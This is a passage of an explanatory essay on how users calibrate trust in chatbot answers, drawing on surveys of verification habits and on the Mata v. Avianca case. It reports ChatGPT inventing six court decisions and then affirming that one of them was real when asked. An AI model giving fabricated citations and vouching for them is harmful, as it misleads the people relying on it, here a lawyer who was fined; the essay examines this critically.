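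A smaller survey, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), did make that distinction. It asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT and similar tools. Of those who used them, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. The last two groups total 62%, close to the larger survey's 66%, so the two results would be consistent if the 66% includes everyone who sometimes skips a check.

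Under the threshold rule, people should check selectively, so neither figure is evidence that they delegate badly. Whether they delegate well depends on which outputs they check. A quarter of the participants said that they decide by how serious a mistake would be. One said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70–80% when the answer has to be correct. Higher stakes raise the threshold for accepting an answer unchecked, not the risk that it is wrong, so this person is probably making reasonable decisions but describing a higher threshold as lower trust.

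Ryser and colleagues also asked how mistakes had affected people's trust. It stayed the same for 49%, fell slightly for 20% and fell a lot for 31%. Some in the last group lost their trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a false answer. Most of those who had noticed false answers in their own use had recognised them by their poor quality, such as contradictions. People can adjust their trust only in response to mistakes they notice, so a well-written wrong answer about a tax threshold can leave it unchanged.

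Participants' reports that they check the output are also doubtful. Some said they always verify it, then mentioned accepting the model's summaries uncritically. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not hold for other users.

There seems to be no 2026 survey of whether buyers or professionals read training summaries or system cards before choosing a model. The nearest evidence is about what people say would reassure them. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) reports that 84% of respondents would be more willing to trust an AI system if someone monitored its accuracy and reliability, and 74% if an independent third party vouched for it. But 83% knew of no law or policy on AI in their country. People are unlikely to look for a document required by a law they don't know exists, although the survey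 ended before the EU began requiring training summaries to be published.

### Six cases that didn't exist

The federal court's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (New York, 2023) describes how a lawyer misjudged a model's coverage. A passenger sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed earlier decisions on whether the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline under an international treaty. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT.

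ChatGPT gave Schwartz decisions that supported his argument, but six of them did not exist. Schwartz told the court that he hadn't thought ChatGPT could make cases up. When he asked it whether one of them was real, the reply was yes. After the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed text that ChatGPT had generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine on Schwartz, his firm and a colleague who had signed the filings, largely because they had stood by the cases after Avianca and the court questioned them.

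Schwartz had treated ChatGPT as a search engine with wide coverage of federal law, when it was composing text from what it had learned in training. He needed to know that it wasn't searching a legal database, and how often the cases it cited on narrow points of federal law were real. A list of its training data wouldn't have corrected his misunderstanding, and might have reinforced it if the list had included court decisions. ChatGPT already carried a general warning about mistakes, but that wasn't enough.

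Even without that information, he could have caught the problem by spending a few minutes looking up each case in a full legal database. Asking ChatGPT to confirm its own citation was quicker but wasn't an independent check.
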